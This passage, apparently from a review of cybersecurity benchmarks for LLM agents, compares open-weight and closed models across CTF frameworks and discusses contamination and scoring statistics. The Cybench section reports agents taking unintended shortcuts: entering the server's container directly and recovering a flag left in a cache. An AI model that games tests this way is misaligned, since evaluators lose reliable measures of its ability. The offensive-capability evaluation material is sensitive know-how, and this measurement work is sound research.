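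On top of this loop they tried several ways of organising the model's reasoning, with one attempt per task:

- In Plan&Solve, the framework lists the available files and the model writes a plan before its first command. It plans again before turn 6. This agent solved 56 of the 85 tasks.
- In ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting", the model writes a thought about the situation before every command. This agent solved 71. The 2023 prompt had forbidden this kind of written reasoning.
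- In Tree of Thoughts, the model proposes five commands at each step, the framework tries each one in a fresh copy of the environment, and an evaluator keeps the two most promising. This agent solved 62, fewer than ReAct, despite doing far more work per step.
- ReAct&Plan extends ReAct to 30 turns and adds one planning step before turn 12. GPT-4o still writes the thoughts and commands, but OpenAI's stronger reasoning model o1-preview writes the plan. This agent solved 76.

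ReAct can also lower scores. When Yang and colleagues tried it with GPT-3.5 on the non-security tasks in InterCode, the success rate rose from 47% to 59% on database queries but fell from 47% to 21% on Bash tasks. Part of that drop may come from the stopping rules, since the basic agent continued until the environment confirmed success, while the ReAct agent had to decide when it had finished.

Finally, Turtayev and colleagues let the agent restart after a failure with a fresh environment and an empty memory. With five attempts, ReAct solved 76 tasks, up from 71, and ReAct&Plan solved 81, up from 76.

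Turtayev and colleagues conclude that "little engineering" may be enough to unlock a model's capabilities, although Palisade Research wrote in its own web summary that the work took "significant effort". Each change was simple, but finding a good combination took weeks. Some of the gain may not carry over to new tasks, because the team refined the agent on the same 85 tasks they used to score it, for instance by installing packages that models had requested.

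### GPT-4o before and after

Both the model and the framework changed in the headline rise from 40% to 95%. A fairer comparison is between GPT-4o's scores under different frameworks on the same 85 tasks.

| Framework | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 26 | 43 (ten attempts) |
| ReAct | 71 | 76 (five attempts) |
| ReAct&Plan, with GPT-4o planning | not reported | 79 (five attempts) |
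| ReAct&Plan, with o1-preview planning | 76 | 81 (five attempts) |

The cleanest comparison is between 26 and 71 tasks solved, because in both cases GPT-4o had one attempt per task and no other model was used. The new framework added 45 of the 59 tasks that GPT-4o had failed. Allowing ten attempts in the original framework added only 17, which left GPT-4o 28 tasks short of its one-attempt score with ReAct.

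The paper's bar chart understates this gain. Its bars for the original framework show 49 tasks solved with one attempt and 53 with ten, but those are the scores of o1-preview and GPT-4.

The 45 tasks also reflect changes other than the thought before each command, since the ReAct agent had the full history, the extra tools and structured output. Turtayev and colleagues don't report a score for those changes without a new prompting strategy. Plan&Solve had the same changes and solved 15 fewer tasks than ReAct, which supports their view that ReAct was the most important single step but does not isolate its effect.

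### Had the models seen the answers?

Turtayev and colleagues suspected contamination because their scores were much higher than earlier ones and an agent running GPT-3.5 sometimes guessed flags that belonged to other tasks. In one case, an agent working on Task 16 used a web address from Task 54 and returned Task 54's flag.

To check, they told the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks and gave it 12 turns per task. It submitted nine correct flags, but only eight different answers, because two of the tasks are duplicates. Seven of the nine took one or two turns, which they read as a sign that those tasks were easy. The other two took longer.

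The agent may have solved some of the easy tasks despite the instruction, in which case nine is too high a count of memorised flags. But a model can remember how to solve a challenge without remembering the flag, and the test would not detect that. Turtayev and colleagues think the training data probably included part of the benchmark, and suggest that this may be why GPT models started from a higher baseline than Gemini.

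Contamination is a weaker explanation for the gain from the framework, because GPT-4o had the same training data when it solved 26 tasks as when it solved 71. A better framework might have helped it use remembered solutions, but memory alone cannot explain the difference. Even if all nine flags came from memory, subtracting them from the final score would leave at least 72 tasks.

Newer tests show some memorisation, but not enough to account for most successes. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) asked models for the flags to the benchmark's 27 reverse-engineering tasks from the descriptions alone, with no files or tools. Claude Opus 4.7 gave two complete flags, and GPT-5 gave none. Both matched at least four consecutive characters of the flag on seven tasks, but this is weaker evidence because picoCTF flags often spell out a phrase about the task, and a model could guess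 part of it. When the researchers renamed the challenges or reworded the descriptions, the models still solved at least 95% of the tasks they had solved before. But the files stayed the same, so the models could have recognised those.

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traces the source of each flag in the trajectories of six recent models. On InterCode-CTF, the median model recovered the flag in 79% of its runs, and for 64% of recovered flags the trajectory showed a working exploit first. Among flags recovered without a working exploit across the study's four benchmarks, agents found 151 exposed where they could read them, worked out 115 by reasoning without running an attack, and got only 17 from memory or by looking up a solution. On easy tasks, reading an exposed flag may not be a shortcut, since in the text-search exercise reading the flag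 out of the file is the intended solution.

Still, models do sometimes recall flags outright. In one InterCode-CTF run, the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro could not download the file it needed, wrote that the challenge was "well-known", and gave the correct flag.

### Model against framework

Turtayev and colleagues ran an ablation to see which parts of the final agent mattered, changing one thing at a time and rerunning the agent with five attempts per task.

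| Change to the final agent | Tasks solved (of 85) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-4o for thoughts and commands | 71 | 10 |
| Original command parsing instead of structured output | 73 | 8 |
| 10 turns instead of 30 | 77 | 4 |
| 10-second limit on each command instead of 5 minutes | 78 | 3 |
| No additional packages | 78 | 3 |
| No planning step | 78 | 3 |
| GPT-4o instead of o1-preview for planning | 79 | 2 |

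Using a smaller model caused the largest loss, and removing structured output caused the second largest. Structured output adds no security knowledge and only helps the framework read the model's chosen action. The other losses are small enough that chance could explain them, since only one result was reported for each version.

The ablation gives only limited evidence about the framework as a whole, because it never removes two of the main changes, the thought before each command and the full history. The agent also has five attempts and is already close to the maximum score, so one part can often make up for the loss of another. The losses from the ablation's five changes to the framework itself add up to 21 tasks, well short of the 38 that separate the final agent from GPT-4o in the original framework with ten attempts.

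GPT-4o-mini solved 71 tasks in the new framework, with o1-preview still doing the planning. In the old framework, GPT-4o solved only 43 and GPT-4 only 53, even with twice as many attempts. On these tasks, the smaller model did better in the new framework than the larger models did in the old one, so the 10 tasks lost with GPT-4o-mini don't show that the model matters more than the framework.

A poor framework can also produce a misleading ranking of models. In the original framework with one attempt, GPT-4 solved 40 tasks and the newer GPT-4o solved 26. Turtayev and colleagues do not explain the difference. Trouble with the command format is a plausible cause, given how much structured output helped, but they do not report a GPT-4 score in the new framework that would test this.

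Newer models seem to need less of this kind of help on easy tasks. Benkraouda and colleagues ran four closed models on the 27 reverse-engineering tasks with four prompting strategies, keeping the rest of the framework fixed. The average solve rate was 86% with the default prompt and 85% with ReAct. Scores varied more between models than between strategies, ranging from 81% to 93% with the default prompt. ReAct's lack of benefit here is partly a ceiling effect. On harder university-level challenges, it raised the scores of all four models, including GPT-5.4's from 34% to 46%.

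All the models that Turtayev and colleagues tested were closed. Their result shows that a framework can help one model solve at least 45 more of the 85 tasks, but it doesn't measure the gain for open-weight models. A weaker model might gain more, because it makes more formatting errors that a framework can prevent, or less, because it cannot use the extra tools and turns. GPT-4o-mini's results could have hinted at which is more likely, but they report no score for it in the original framework. Open-weight scores on these tasks came later, and some are still low. In *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, Nordio and Lotto (2026) found that a small Gemma 4 model solved 23% in a basic loop and 39% in a more elaborate framework.

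## NYU CTF Bench and Cybench: the first direct comparisons of open and closed models

Palisade's experiments with InterCode-CTF used only closed models. Two benchmarks published in 2024, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench, each tested open-weight and closed models on the same tasks in the same framework. The open-weight models solved none of the 200 tasks in NYU CTF Bench, but on Cybench two of the three solved as many tasks as Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and one fewer than OpenAI's o1-preview. The two frameworks took commands from the models in different ways, which probably explains much of the difference.

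### The NYU framework and its results

Shao and colleagues collected 568 challenges from the CSAW contests. When they published, they had validated 200 of them, from the 2017 to 2023 contests. They checked by hand that each challenge had all its files and that any server it needed still accepted connections.

The agent worked in a Linux container with compilers, debuggers and mathematical software, and could install more. The framework offered its disassembler and decompiler only for reverse engineering and binary exploitation challenges, so that a model would not waste turns trying to decompile a Python script. The prompt included the challenge's category and its points value, a rough indication of how hard the organisers thought it was.

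A challenge counted as solved if a model succeeded in at least one of five attempts. Models also had a 48-hour limit, based on the contests. Shao and colleagues list no failures from running out of time, so the limits on turns and tokens seem to have mattered more.

They tested three closed models and two open-weight ones, which the results call simply Mixtral and LLaMA. The framework supported only one version of Mixtral, 8x7B, and one size of Llama, Llama 3 70B. Converted from percentages to numbers of challenges, the results are:

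| Category | Challenges | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 52 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Forensics | 15 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Binary exploitation | 39 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse engineering | 51 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Web | 19 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Miscellaneous | 24 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 200 | 10 (5%) | 8 (4%) | 8 (4%) | 0 | 0 |

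The closed models also did badly, and the differences among them are too small to mean much. The difference between eight solved challenges and none is harder to attribute to chance. If two models were equally capable, and eight challenges were each solved by only one of them, the chance that the same model solved all eight would be under 1%.

Shao and colleagues also compared the models with human teams. In the 2022 finals, Claude 3 scored 1,500 points against a human median of 1,321, but it scored nothing in either round of 2023. Zhang and colleagues point out that the 2023 contest came after Claude 3's training cutoff, so contamination may have helped it in 2022. GPT-4, by contrast, scored in the 2023 qualifiers but not in 2022. A single challenge can be worth 500 points, so these totals may come from very few solved challenges.

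The paper prints a successful run on an Android challenge from 2023, but its tables show that none of the five models solved that challenge. The run presumably came from outside the scored experiment.

### What the zero measured

Shao and colleagues sorted the failures into five types. The table gives each type's share of a model's failures, in percent.

| Recorded reason | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 | Mixtral | Llama 3 |
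|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave up or returned no answer | 38 | 47 | 53 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran out of turns | 25 | 18 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Ran out of tokens | 5 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Could not connect to the challenge | 7 | 11 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 25 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The open-weight models always failed in the same way, which weak security skill does not explain, though it could explain why they solved nothing. A model that can use the tools but is bad at hacking should sometimes run out of turns or give up, as all three closed models did. It is also odd that the open-weight models had no connection failures, because if they had regularly tried to reach the challenge servers, some of those attempts should have failed as well.

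The most likely explanation is that the open-weight models had trouble using the tools. A model with native function calling is trained to output tool requests in a fixed structure that software can read directly. Llama 3 and Mixtral lacked this feature (Anthropic's models had it in part), so the framework had them write their requests in XML or YAML, two structured text formats. If a model made a formatting mistake or described a command in ordinary prose, the command would not run. Without any output, the model could only guess the flag, and a guess would count as a wrong answer.

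In one of the solved reverse-engineering challenges, the model decompiled a program and saw that it would print the flag after any 12-character input. The flag depended on data that the model couldn't identify in the code, so the model ran the program with 12 arbitrary characters and got the flag. A model that understood the code equally well could still have failed if its commands never ran.

The failure labels alone can't confirm this explanation. A quarter of GPT-4's failures are also labeled "wrong answer", so the label does not always mean a formatting problem. None of the five types covers a malformed tool request, so the framework may have put such requests under "wrong answer" by default. Both models may also have written valid requests, misread the output and submitted false flags every time, although it would be strange if they never ran out of turns. Refusals are not the cause,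 because Shao and colleagues saw none.

The framework's logs include every prompt, response, tool output and debugging message, so a researcher could count how many of Llama 3's responses contained a valid request and read what it did with the output. Shao and colleagues published this kind of analysis only for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, covering 31 conversations about one web challenge. Even complete logs could show only that the interface had failed. Researchers would need to run the open-weight models again with a working interface to find out how many challenges they could have solved.

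### How Cybench works

Cybench came close to doing that, though with different tasks. Every model in its framework, open or closed, wrote a line beginning "Command:" followed by a Bash command, or "Answer:" followed by a flag, instead of using native function calling. The models still had to follow a format, but it was simple and the same for all of them.

Cybench's 40 tasks come from HackTheBox (17), SekaiCTF (12), GlacierCTF (9) and Hong Kong's HKCERT contest (2). Sixteen are cryptography tasks and two are binary exploitation, so a model's overall score depends heavily on how well it solves cryptography tasks.

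Zhang and colleagues measured difficulty by first solve time, the time the fastest human team took in the original contest, instead of by points, which organisers usually set according to how hard they expect a challenge to be. They chose tasks whose times rise roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. The measure is objective but imprecise. For HackTheBox, it is the fastest time among the eight teams that solved every challenge, and for HKCERT the researchers estimated it from announcements in a chat channel. The contests also attracted different teams, so equal times in different contests don't necessarily mean equal difficulty.

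The researchers wrote a script that solves each task, which proves that the task can be solved in the agent's environment. They also read the agents' runs, where they found two unintended shortcuts and then closed them off. One agent had entered the server's container directly instead of attacking the server over the network, and another had recovered a flag that the set-up process left in a cache.

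Most tasks were too hard for the models of 2024, so Zhang and colleagues divided each one into subtasks, which are questions that lead towards the flag. The agent has five turns and one answer for each question. In a task about a login page protected by one-time codes, the agent has to identify the file that contains the credentials, the file that contains the flaw, the operator that causes the flaw, the type of value that gets past it, and finally the flag. GPT-4o got everything right except the file that contains the flaw.

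Cybench reports three scores. The unguided score is the share of tasks the agent solves without the subtask questions. The subtask-guided score is the share of tasks in which it finds the flag after working through those questions, and the subtask score is the share of all questions it answers correctly.

### Eight models in one framework

Each model had one attempt at each task. The last column is the share of subtasks for which the agent submitted an answer, right or wrong, before it ran out of turns.

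| Model | Solved unguided (of 40) | Solved with guidance (of 40) | Subtasks correct | Subtasks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 6 | 44% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 7 | 29% | 49% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 4 | 5 | 37% | 65% |
| o1-preview | 4 | 4 | 47% | 78% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (open) | 3 | 6 | 20% | 43% |
| Mixtral 8x22B (open) | 3 | 2 | 15% | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3 | 2 | 12% | 22% |
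| Llama 3 70B (open) | 2 | 3 | 8% | 24% |

Llama 3 70B came last in Cybench, but it solved two tasks. What appears to be the same model solved none of the 200 challenges in NYU CTF Bench, even though many were easy and it had five attempts at each. The benchmarks use different tasks, and the two it solved in Cybench took the fastest humans only 2 and 9 minutes. Still, this is the best evidence from 2024 that the interface was largely responsible for the earlier score of zero.

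Without guidance, no model solved a task with a first solve time above 11 minutes. Only 11 tasks were at or below that time, and the eight models together solved eight of them. No model solved any of the other 32 tasks in the benchmark, so the unguided comparison depends on eight tasks.

Guidance raised Llama 3.1 405B's score from three tasks to six, the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. Llama may have had more trouble deciding what to do next than carrying it out, as the open-weight models in PentestEval did. But it also failed one task with guidance that it had solved without it, so part of the change is variation between runs.

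Contamination may have favored Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the strongest closed model. Of the models whose training cutoff is public, it was the only one with a cutoff late enough to cover all the tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the other models' successes were on tasks released after those models' cutoffs.

### What a difference of two tasks means

Of the 40 tasks, GPT-4o solved five without guidance and Llama 3.1 405B solved three. Isozaki and colleagues compared the same two models in PentestGPT, where Llama did better. Because both models attempted the same 40 tasks, the uncertainty in the comparison depends on the four that only one model solved. GPT-4o solved three of these and Llama solved one. Both models solved two other tasks, and neither solved the remaining 34.

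Let b be the number of tasks that only GPT-4o solved, c the number that only Llama solved, and n the total. Then

difference = (b − c) / n = (3 − 1) / 40 = 0.05

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(4 − 0.1) / 40 ≈ 0.049

An approximate 95% confidence interval is 0.05 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or from −4.7 to +14.7 percentage points. That range runs from Llama solving two more tasks than GPT-4o to GPT-4o solving six more than Llama. The formula is rough when the models differ on so few tasks, but an exact calculation leads to the same conclusion. Two equally good models that differed on four tasks would split them 3–1 or more unevenly about 63% of the time.

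The one task that only Llama solved was the easiest in the benchmark. GPT-4o failed it in the single-attempt comparison but solved it when Zhang and colleagues later allowed three attempts.

Even the largest gap in unguided scores between a closed model and Llama 3.1 405B is inconclusive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the three tasks that Llama solved and four more. If two models were equally good and differed on four tasks, one of them would solve all four about 12% of the time.

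In the subtask scoring, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered more questions correctly than Llama 3.1 405B on 28 tasks, fewer on one, and the same number on 11, which is far too lopsided to be chance. GPT-4o did better than Llama on 13 tasks and worse on seven, with 20 ties, and a split that uneven would arise by chance about a quarter of the time. So Claude, the best closed model, had a real lead over Llama, the best open-weight one, but the results don't establish whether GPT-4o did. Gemini 1.5 Pro, also closed, answered fewer questions correctly than either Llama or Mixtral, so the closed models were not all ahead of the open-weight ones.

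### Four frameworks for two closed models

Zhang and colleagues then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o in four versions of the framework, allowing three attempts per task. In the action-only version, the model gives just a command or an answer, without the standard version's other four fields. The terminal version lets the agent type into a continuous session, so it can keep a program open or interrupt one that is taking too long. The last version adds web search.

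| Framework | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, unguided | GPT-4o, unguided | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, guided | GPT-4o, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Action-only | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Terminal | 8 | 4 | 11 | 8 |
| Web search | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |

Without guidance, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o solve the same number of tasks in the standard framework, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet solves twice as many as GPT-4o in the terminal version. Most differences in the table are only one or two tasks and could be chance, but the trajectories show a specific cause for some of GPT-4o's trouble with the terminal.

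In that version, a command runs only if it ends with a newline character, the equivalent of pressing Enter. GPT-4o often left it out. In one run it got no output, treated the terminal as faulty, and used eight more of its 15 turns before adding a newline, then went back to omitting it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet added the newline every time. GPT-4o was one of the strongest models available, so Llama 3 and Mixtral may well have had similar problems with the NYU framework's more complicated format.

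The written reflection seems to have helped in at least one case, a forensics task whose flag was split into two pieces. In the standard framework, GPT-4o decoded one piece, noted that it looked incomplete, and found the other. In all three action-only attempts, it submitted an incomplete or wrong flag as soon as it had one.

Letting the models keep their full history, with up to about 128,000 tokens of input instead of 6,000, made no clear difference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved six tasks instead of seven, and GPT-4o again solved five. The log that the standard framework requires may be enough for runs of 15 turns.

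Allowing more turns may have had a larger effect. Zhang and colleagues cite a test by the US and British AI safety institutes, which allowed 100 turns. An upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 26.5% on Cybench and solved a task with a first solve time of 75 minutes. But the institutes also used a newer model and a different framework, so the gain can't be clearly attributed to any one change.

### Cybench in 2026

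Anthropic's strongest models now solve every Cybench task that the company runs. *Section 3* of an online summary of its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives single-attempt success rates of 89% for Claude Opus 4.5, 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and 100% for both Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran 35 of the 40 tasks because of infrastructure limits. Its February card for Opus 4.6, quoted in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), had already described all of the company's current cyber evaluations as saturated.

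For open-weight models, the most useful scores come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body within NIST. Its *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* (2025) puts open and closed models side by side:

| Model | Cybench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 73.5% |
| gpt-oss (open) | 49.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 46.9% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 40.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 40.0% |
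| DeepSeek R1-0528 (open) | 35.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (open) | 16.7% |

GPT-5 leads gpt-oss by 24 points, or nearly ten of the 40 tasks, and Kimi K2 Thinking by 33.5 points. The gap between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 Thinking is clearly larger than chance would produce, since a rough 95% interval for a difference of that size on 40 tasks is about 20 points either way. The scores of gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4 differ by a single task.

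Open-weight scores can differ greatly between reports. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), about an open-weight coding model from Meta, gives scores of 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b, 25% for both Qwen3-Coder and Meta's own model, and 17.5% for Llama 4 Maverick. A task counted as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded, which should have raised the scores, yet the gpt-oss score is 22 points below CAISI's. The framework and its settings are a more likely cause than the model. CAISI doesn't give the size of its gpt-oss model, but if it used the smaller one, the model is an even less likely explanation.

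The low scores in the Meta report mainly show what those four models can do in that particular set-up. The report's broader conclusion, that the scores are a sign of the limits of frontier language models in general, does not hold because closed models were solving nearly all of the same benchmark by then.

Other differences make reports harder to compare. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) uses a version with 39 tasks, allows three submissions per attempt instead of one, and averages over three runs. Small gains are also hard to interpret. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon reports an improvement of 7.5%, or three tasks if that means percentage points, over an earlier closed model, Nova 1.0 Pro.

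Cybench therefore still separated the open-weight models of late 2025 from the best closed ones. Claude Opus 4.5, released in the same month as Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 89% in Anthropic's tests, while Kimi scored 40% in CAISI's. The different set-ups must explain some of that 49-point gap, but probably not all of it, since the discrepancy for gpt-oss was only 22 points.

The benchmark can no longer measure how far ahead the leading closed models are, because a model that solves every task cannot score any higher. An open-weight model that also reached 100% might still be behind. Evaluators have mostly turned to harder tests. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (2026) highlights ExploitBench and ExploitGym among its cyber results. CAISI used ExploitBench to compare the open-weight Kimi K3 with other models in 2026, and AISI tracks the gap between open and closed models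 on its own set of tasks.

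## EnIGMA and EnIGMA+: twelve models in one framework

Cybench tested open-weight and closed models in one framework, but in unguided runs the models solved only eight different tasks between them. In 2025, researchers at Amazon compared twelve models, nine of them open-weight, on 323 tasks from InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench. They used EnIGMA+, their modified version of the earlier EnIGMA framework. The best closed model solved 126 tasks and the best open-weight model solved 98. Most of that difference came from NYU CTF Bench.

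### Tools that stay open between turns

In a basic agent loop, the agent sees a command's output only after the command finishes. This is fine for listing files but works badly for a debugger, which pauses another program partway through and waits for instructions, or for a challenge server that sends a prompt and waits for a reply. If the agent starts one of these as an ordinary command, the turn hangs. The agent can script its replies in advance, but then it has to guess what the server or debugger will output.

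EnIGMA gives the model commands that keep such a session open across several turns, so the agent can look at one result before choosing the next step. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists these commands. The debugger commands let the agent start a program, set a breakpoint (a place where the program should pause), run to it, move forward a few instructions, and inspect the program's state. The connection commands let it connect to a server, send one line at a time, and disconnect. After every turn, the prompt shows the open session, the current file and the current directory.

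Other commands come from SWE-agent, a framework for software engineering. They include a file viewer that displays 100 lines at a time and an editor that rejects changes that would introduce a syntax error into a Python file. EnIGMA adds commands that decompile or disassemble a single function of a program, so the model does not have to read the whole program at once.

Command output can be very long. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that EnIGMA uses a language model to summarise it before the main agent reads it. PentestGPT's parsing module did much the same job.

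### Did the interactive tools help?

The best available test compares EnIGMA with D-CIPHER, which has no interactive tools and instead divides the work among several agents. One agent explores the challenge and writes the opening prompt, a planner decides what to do, and an executor with a fresh conversation carries out each task and reports back.

Published results disagree about which is better. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) quotes scores on NYU CTF Bench of 19.0% for D-CIPHER and 13.5% for EnIGMA, and attributes the difference to D-CIPHER's three agents. But Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, ran both frameworks with the same three closed models and found the opposite. They allowed three attempts at each of 180 challenges from the benchmark and spent at most about $3 on each attempt. Converted from percentages, the numbers of challenges solved are:

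| Model | EnIGMA | D-CIPHER |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 35 | 26 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 23 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 | 19 |

EnIGMA also solved more of the new challenges from five live contests, averaging 7.2% against 5.3%. Both frameworks used the same models and budget, so this comparison is better evidence than two scores from separate papers.

The failures fit the idea that interactive tools help. Attempts that hung because the agent had opened a program that waited for input, or because a script never finished, made up 39% of D-CIPHER's failures and 21% of EnIGMA's. The frameworks differ in many other ways, though, so the tools may not fully explain the difference. They are clearly not essential on easy tasks, since Turtayev and colleagues beat EnIGMA on InterCode-CTF without them.

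### What EnIGMA+ changed

Zhuo and colleagues made three changes to EnIGMA so that they could test many models. The first was to run tasks in parallel. EnIGMA ran them one after another and took one to three days for about 300 challenges. EnIGMA+ gives each container its own network interface so that tasks don't interfere with each other, and the same evaluation takes less than five hours.

EnIGMA+ also replaces EnIGMA's summariser with a lighter component called the Simple Summarizer. The old summariser relied on a language model, which can summarise only what fits in its context window, and decompiled programs were sometimes too long for some of the models. This presumably handicapped models with short context windows in particular.

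The third change was to the stopping rule. EnIGMA stopped an attempt once it had cost $3, whereas EnIGMA+ stops it after 40 turns.

### Why the stopping rule matters

Under a spending limit, a cheap model gets more turns than an expensive one. If a turn costs 10 cents with one model and 1 cent with another, $3 pays for 30 turns with the first and 300 with the second. The score therefore depends partly on prices and could change if a company cut them. An open-weight model may have several prices, because different companies can host it.

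For this experiment, Zhuo and colleagues report costs of $44.44 for the tasks Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved and $2.81 for those the open-weight DeepSeek-V3-0324 solved. These are most likely totals, since $44 would be implausibly high for a single run of at most 40 turns. If so, a solved task cost about 35 cents with Claude and 3 cents with DeepSeek.

A $3 limit also stops many runs. In tests by Lee and colleagues, 58% of EnIGMA's failed attempts ended for this reason. Some might have succeeded with more money, so the scores partly measure each model's cost efficiency.

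The ranking of two closed models reverses between the experiments. In EnIGMA, with the $3 limit, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 31 challenges and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 22. In EnIGMA+, with the 40-turn limit, Claude solved about 120 of 323 tasks and Gemini about 108. Claude was roughly six times as expensive per solved task, so the change from a cost limit to a turn limit is a plausible cause. But the experiments also used different sets of tasks and numbers of attempts, and the gap between the two models in either experiment could be chance.

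The better rule depends on the purpose. An attacker with a fixed budget can run a cheap model for longer or retry more often, and a turn limit hides that advantage. For comparing skill, a turn limit seems fairer because every model gets the same number of chances to act, though it still favors a model that puts a long script into one turn over one that sends a single short command.

Extra attempts are cheap but may not help much. When Zhuo and colleagues ran the open-weight Qwen3-14B several times on NYU CTF Bench, its success rate rose only from 2.0% with one attempt to 3.0% with two.

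### The twelve models

The 323 tasks are those from the three benchmarks that Zhuo and colleagues could run. They excluded nine InterCode-CTF tasks, for much the same reasons as Turtayev and colleagues, and eight NYU challenges with missing files or server configurations. They also repaired three other tasks.

The fullest set of results is in a second paper by the same group, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). All the scores below are zero-shot. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved by the strongest closed model and the nine open-weight ones, with the number solved in the last column.

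| Model | InterCode-CTF (91 tasks) | NYU CTF Bench (192) | Cybench (40) | All 323 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (closed) | 86.8 | 18.2 | 30.0 | 39.0 (126) |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 82.5 | 6.2 | 27.5 | 30.3 (98) |
| Kimi K2 | 72.5 | 4.7 | 15.0 | 25.1 (81) |
| Qwen3-Coder | 70.3 | 5.7 | 10.0 | 24.5 (79) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 68.1 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 23.2 (75) |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.0 | 4.7 | 5.0 | 20.3 (about 66) |
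| Qwen3-14B | 55.0 | 2.6 | 12.5 | 18.6 (60) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 44.0 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 14.9 (48) |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.5 | 0.8 | 5.0 | 14.2 (about 46) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 34.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 (35) |

The other two closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, solved 37.2% and 33.4% of all tasks. All three closed models finished ahead of every open-weight model, but Gemini's lead over DeepSeek was only about ten tasks, which could be due to chance.

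Every open-weight model solved at least one challenge on NYU CTF Bench. In the benchmark's original framework, Llama 3 and Mixtral had solved none in five attempts per challenge. The models tested here are newer, so the change of framework can't explain all of the improvement. But some of them have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the Llama 3 model tested earlier, which makes it less likely that Llama 3 and Mixtral failed because they completely lacked the ability.

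Larger models did better within each Qwen family, partly because smaller ones got stuck more often. Among runs that stayed within the turn and context limits, Zhuo and colleagues counted those in which the agent repeated the same action three times in a row. On NYU CTF Bench, this happened in 44% of runs with Qwen3-8B, 27% with the 14B model and 23% with the 32B model. Even on the easy InterCode-CTF tasks, the 8B model looped in 36% of runs, compared with 7% for the 32B model.

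### Inconsistencies in the two papers

*Cyber-Zero* gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet an overall score of 43.3% (140 solved tasks), both in the text and in the table of costs, whereas *CTF-Dojo* gives it 39.0% (126 tasks). The lower figure is safer to use because it matches the separate benchmark scores, which correspond to 79, 35 and 12 solved tasks. The higher figure may come from a different run. If it is correct, Claude's lead over DeepSeek is 42 tasks instead of 28.

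The Qwen3 scores also vary. The costs table in *Cyber-Zero* gives zero-shot scores of 22.0% for the 32B model, 20.1% for the 14B and 13.3% for the 8B, while the main results give 20.3%, 18.6% and 14.2%. *CTF-Dojo* describes one run per task in one place and three in another, so some scores may be averages. Averaging would also explain why two of the InterCode-CTF percentages don't match a whole number of tasks. The discrepancies are about five tasks at most, and differences of that size between models should be given little weight.

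*Cyber-Zero* and *CTF-Dojo* report identical scores for Qwen2.5 under different names. *Cyber-Zero* calls the models Qwen2.5-Instruct, which suggests the general-purpose version, and *CTF-Dojo* calls them Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, the version for programming. The second name is probably right, because both papers cite the Qwen2.5-Coder technical report as the source of the models.

DeepSeek-V3-0324 is an open-weight model, and *CTF-Dojo* lists it as one, but the abstract of *Cyber-Zero* calls it proprietary. If it were counted as proprietary, the best open-weight model would be Kimi K2, and Claude's lead would grow from 28 tasks to 45.

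### The gap on each benchmark

The lead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet over DeepSeek-V3-0324 looks quite different from one benchmark to another:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InterCode-CTF | 91 | 79 | 75 | 4 |
| NYU CTF Bench | 192 | 35 | 12 | 23 |
| Cybench | 40 | 12 | 11 | 1 |
| All | 323 | 126 | 98 | 28 |

The overall score counts every task equally, so a benchmark with more tasks has more influence. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet the calculation is

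(91/323) × 86.8 + (192/323) × 18.2 + (40/323) × 30.0 ≈ 39.0

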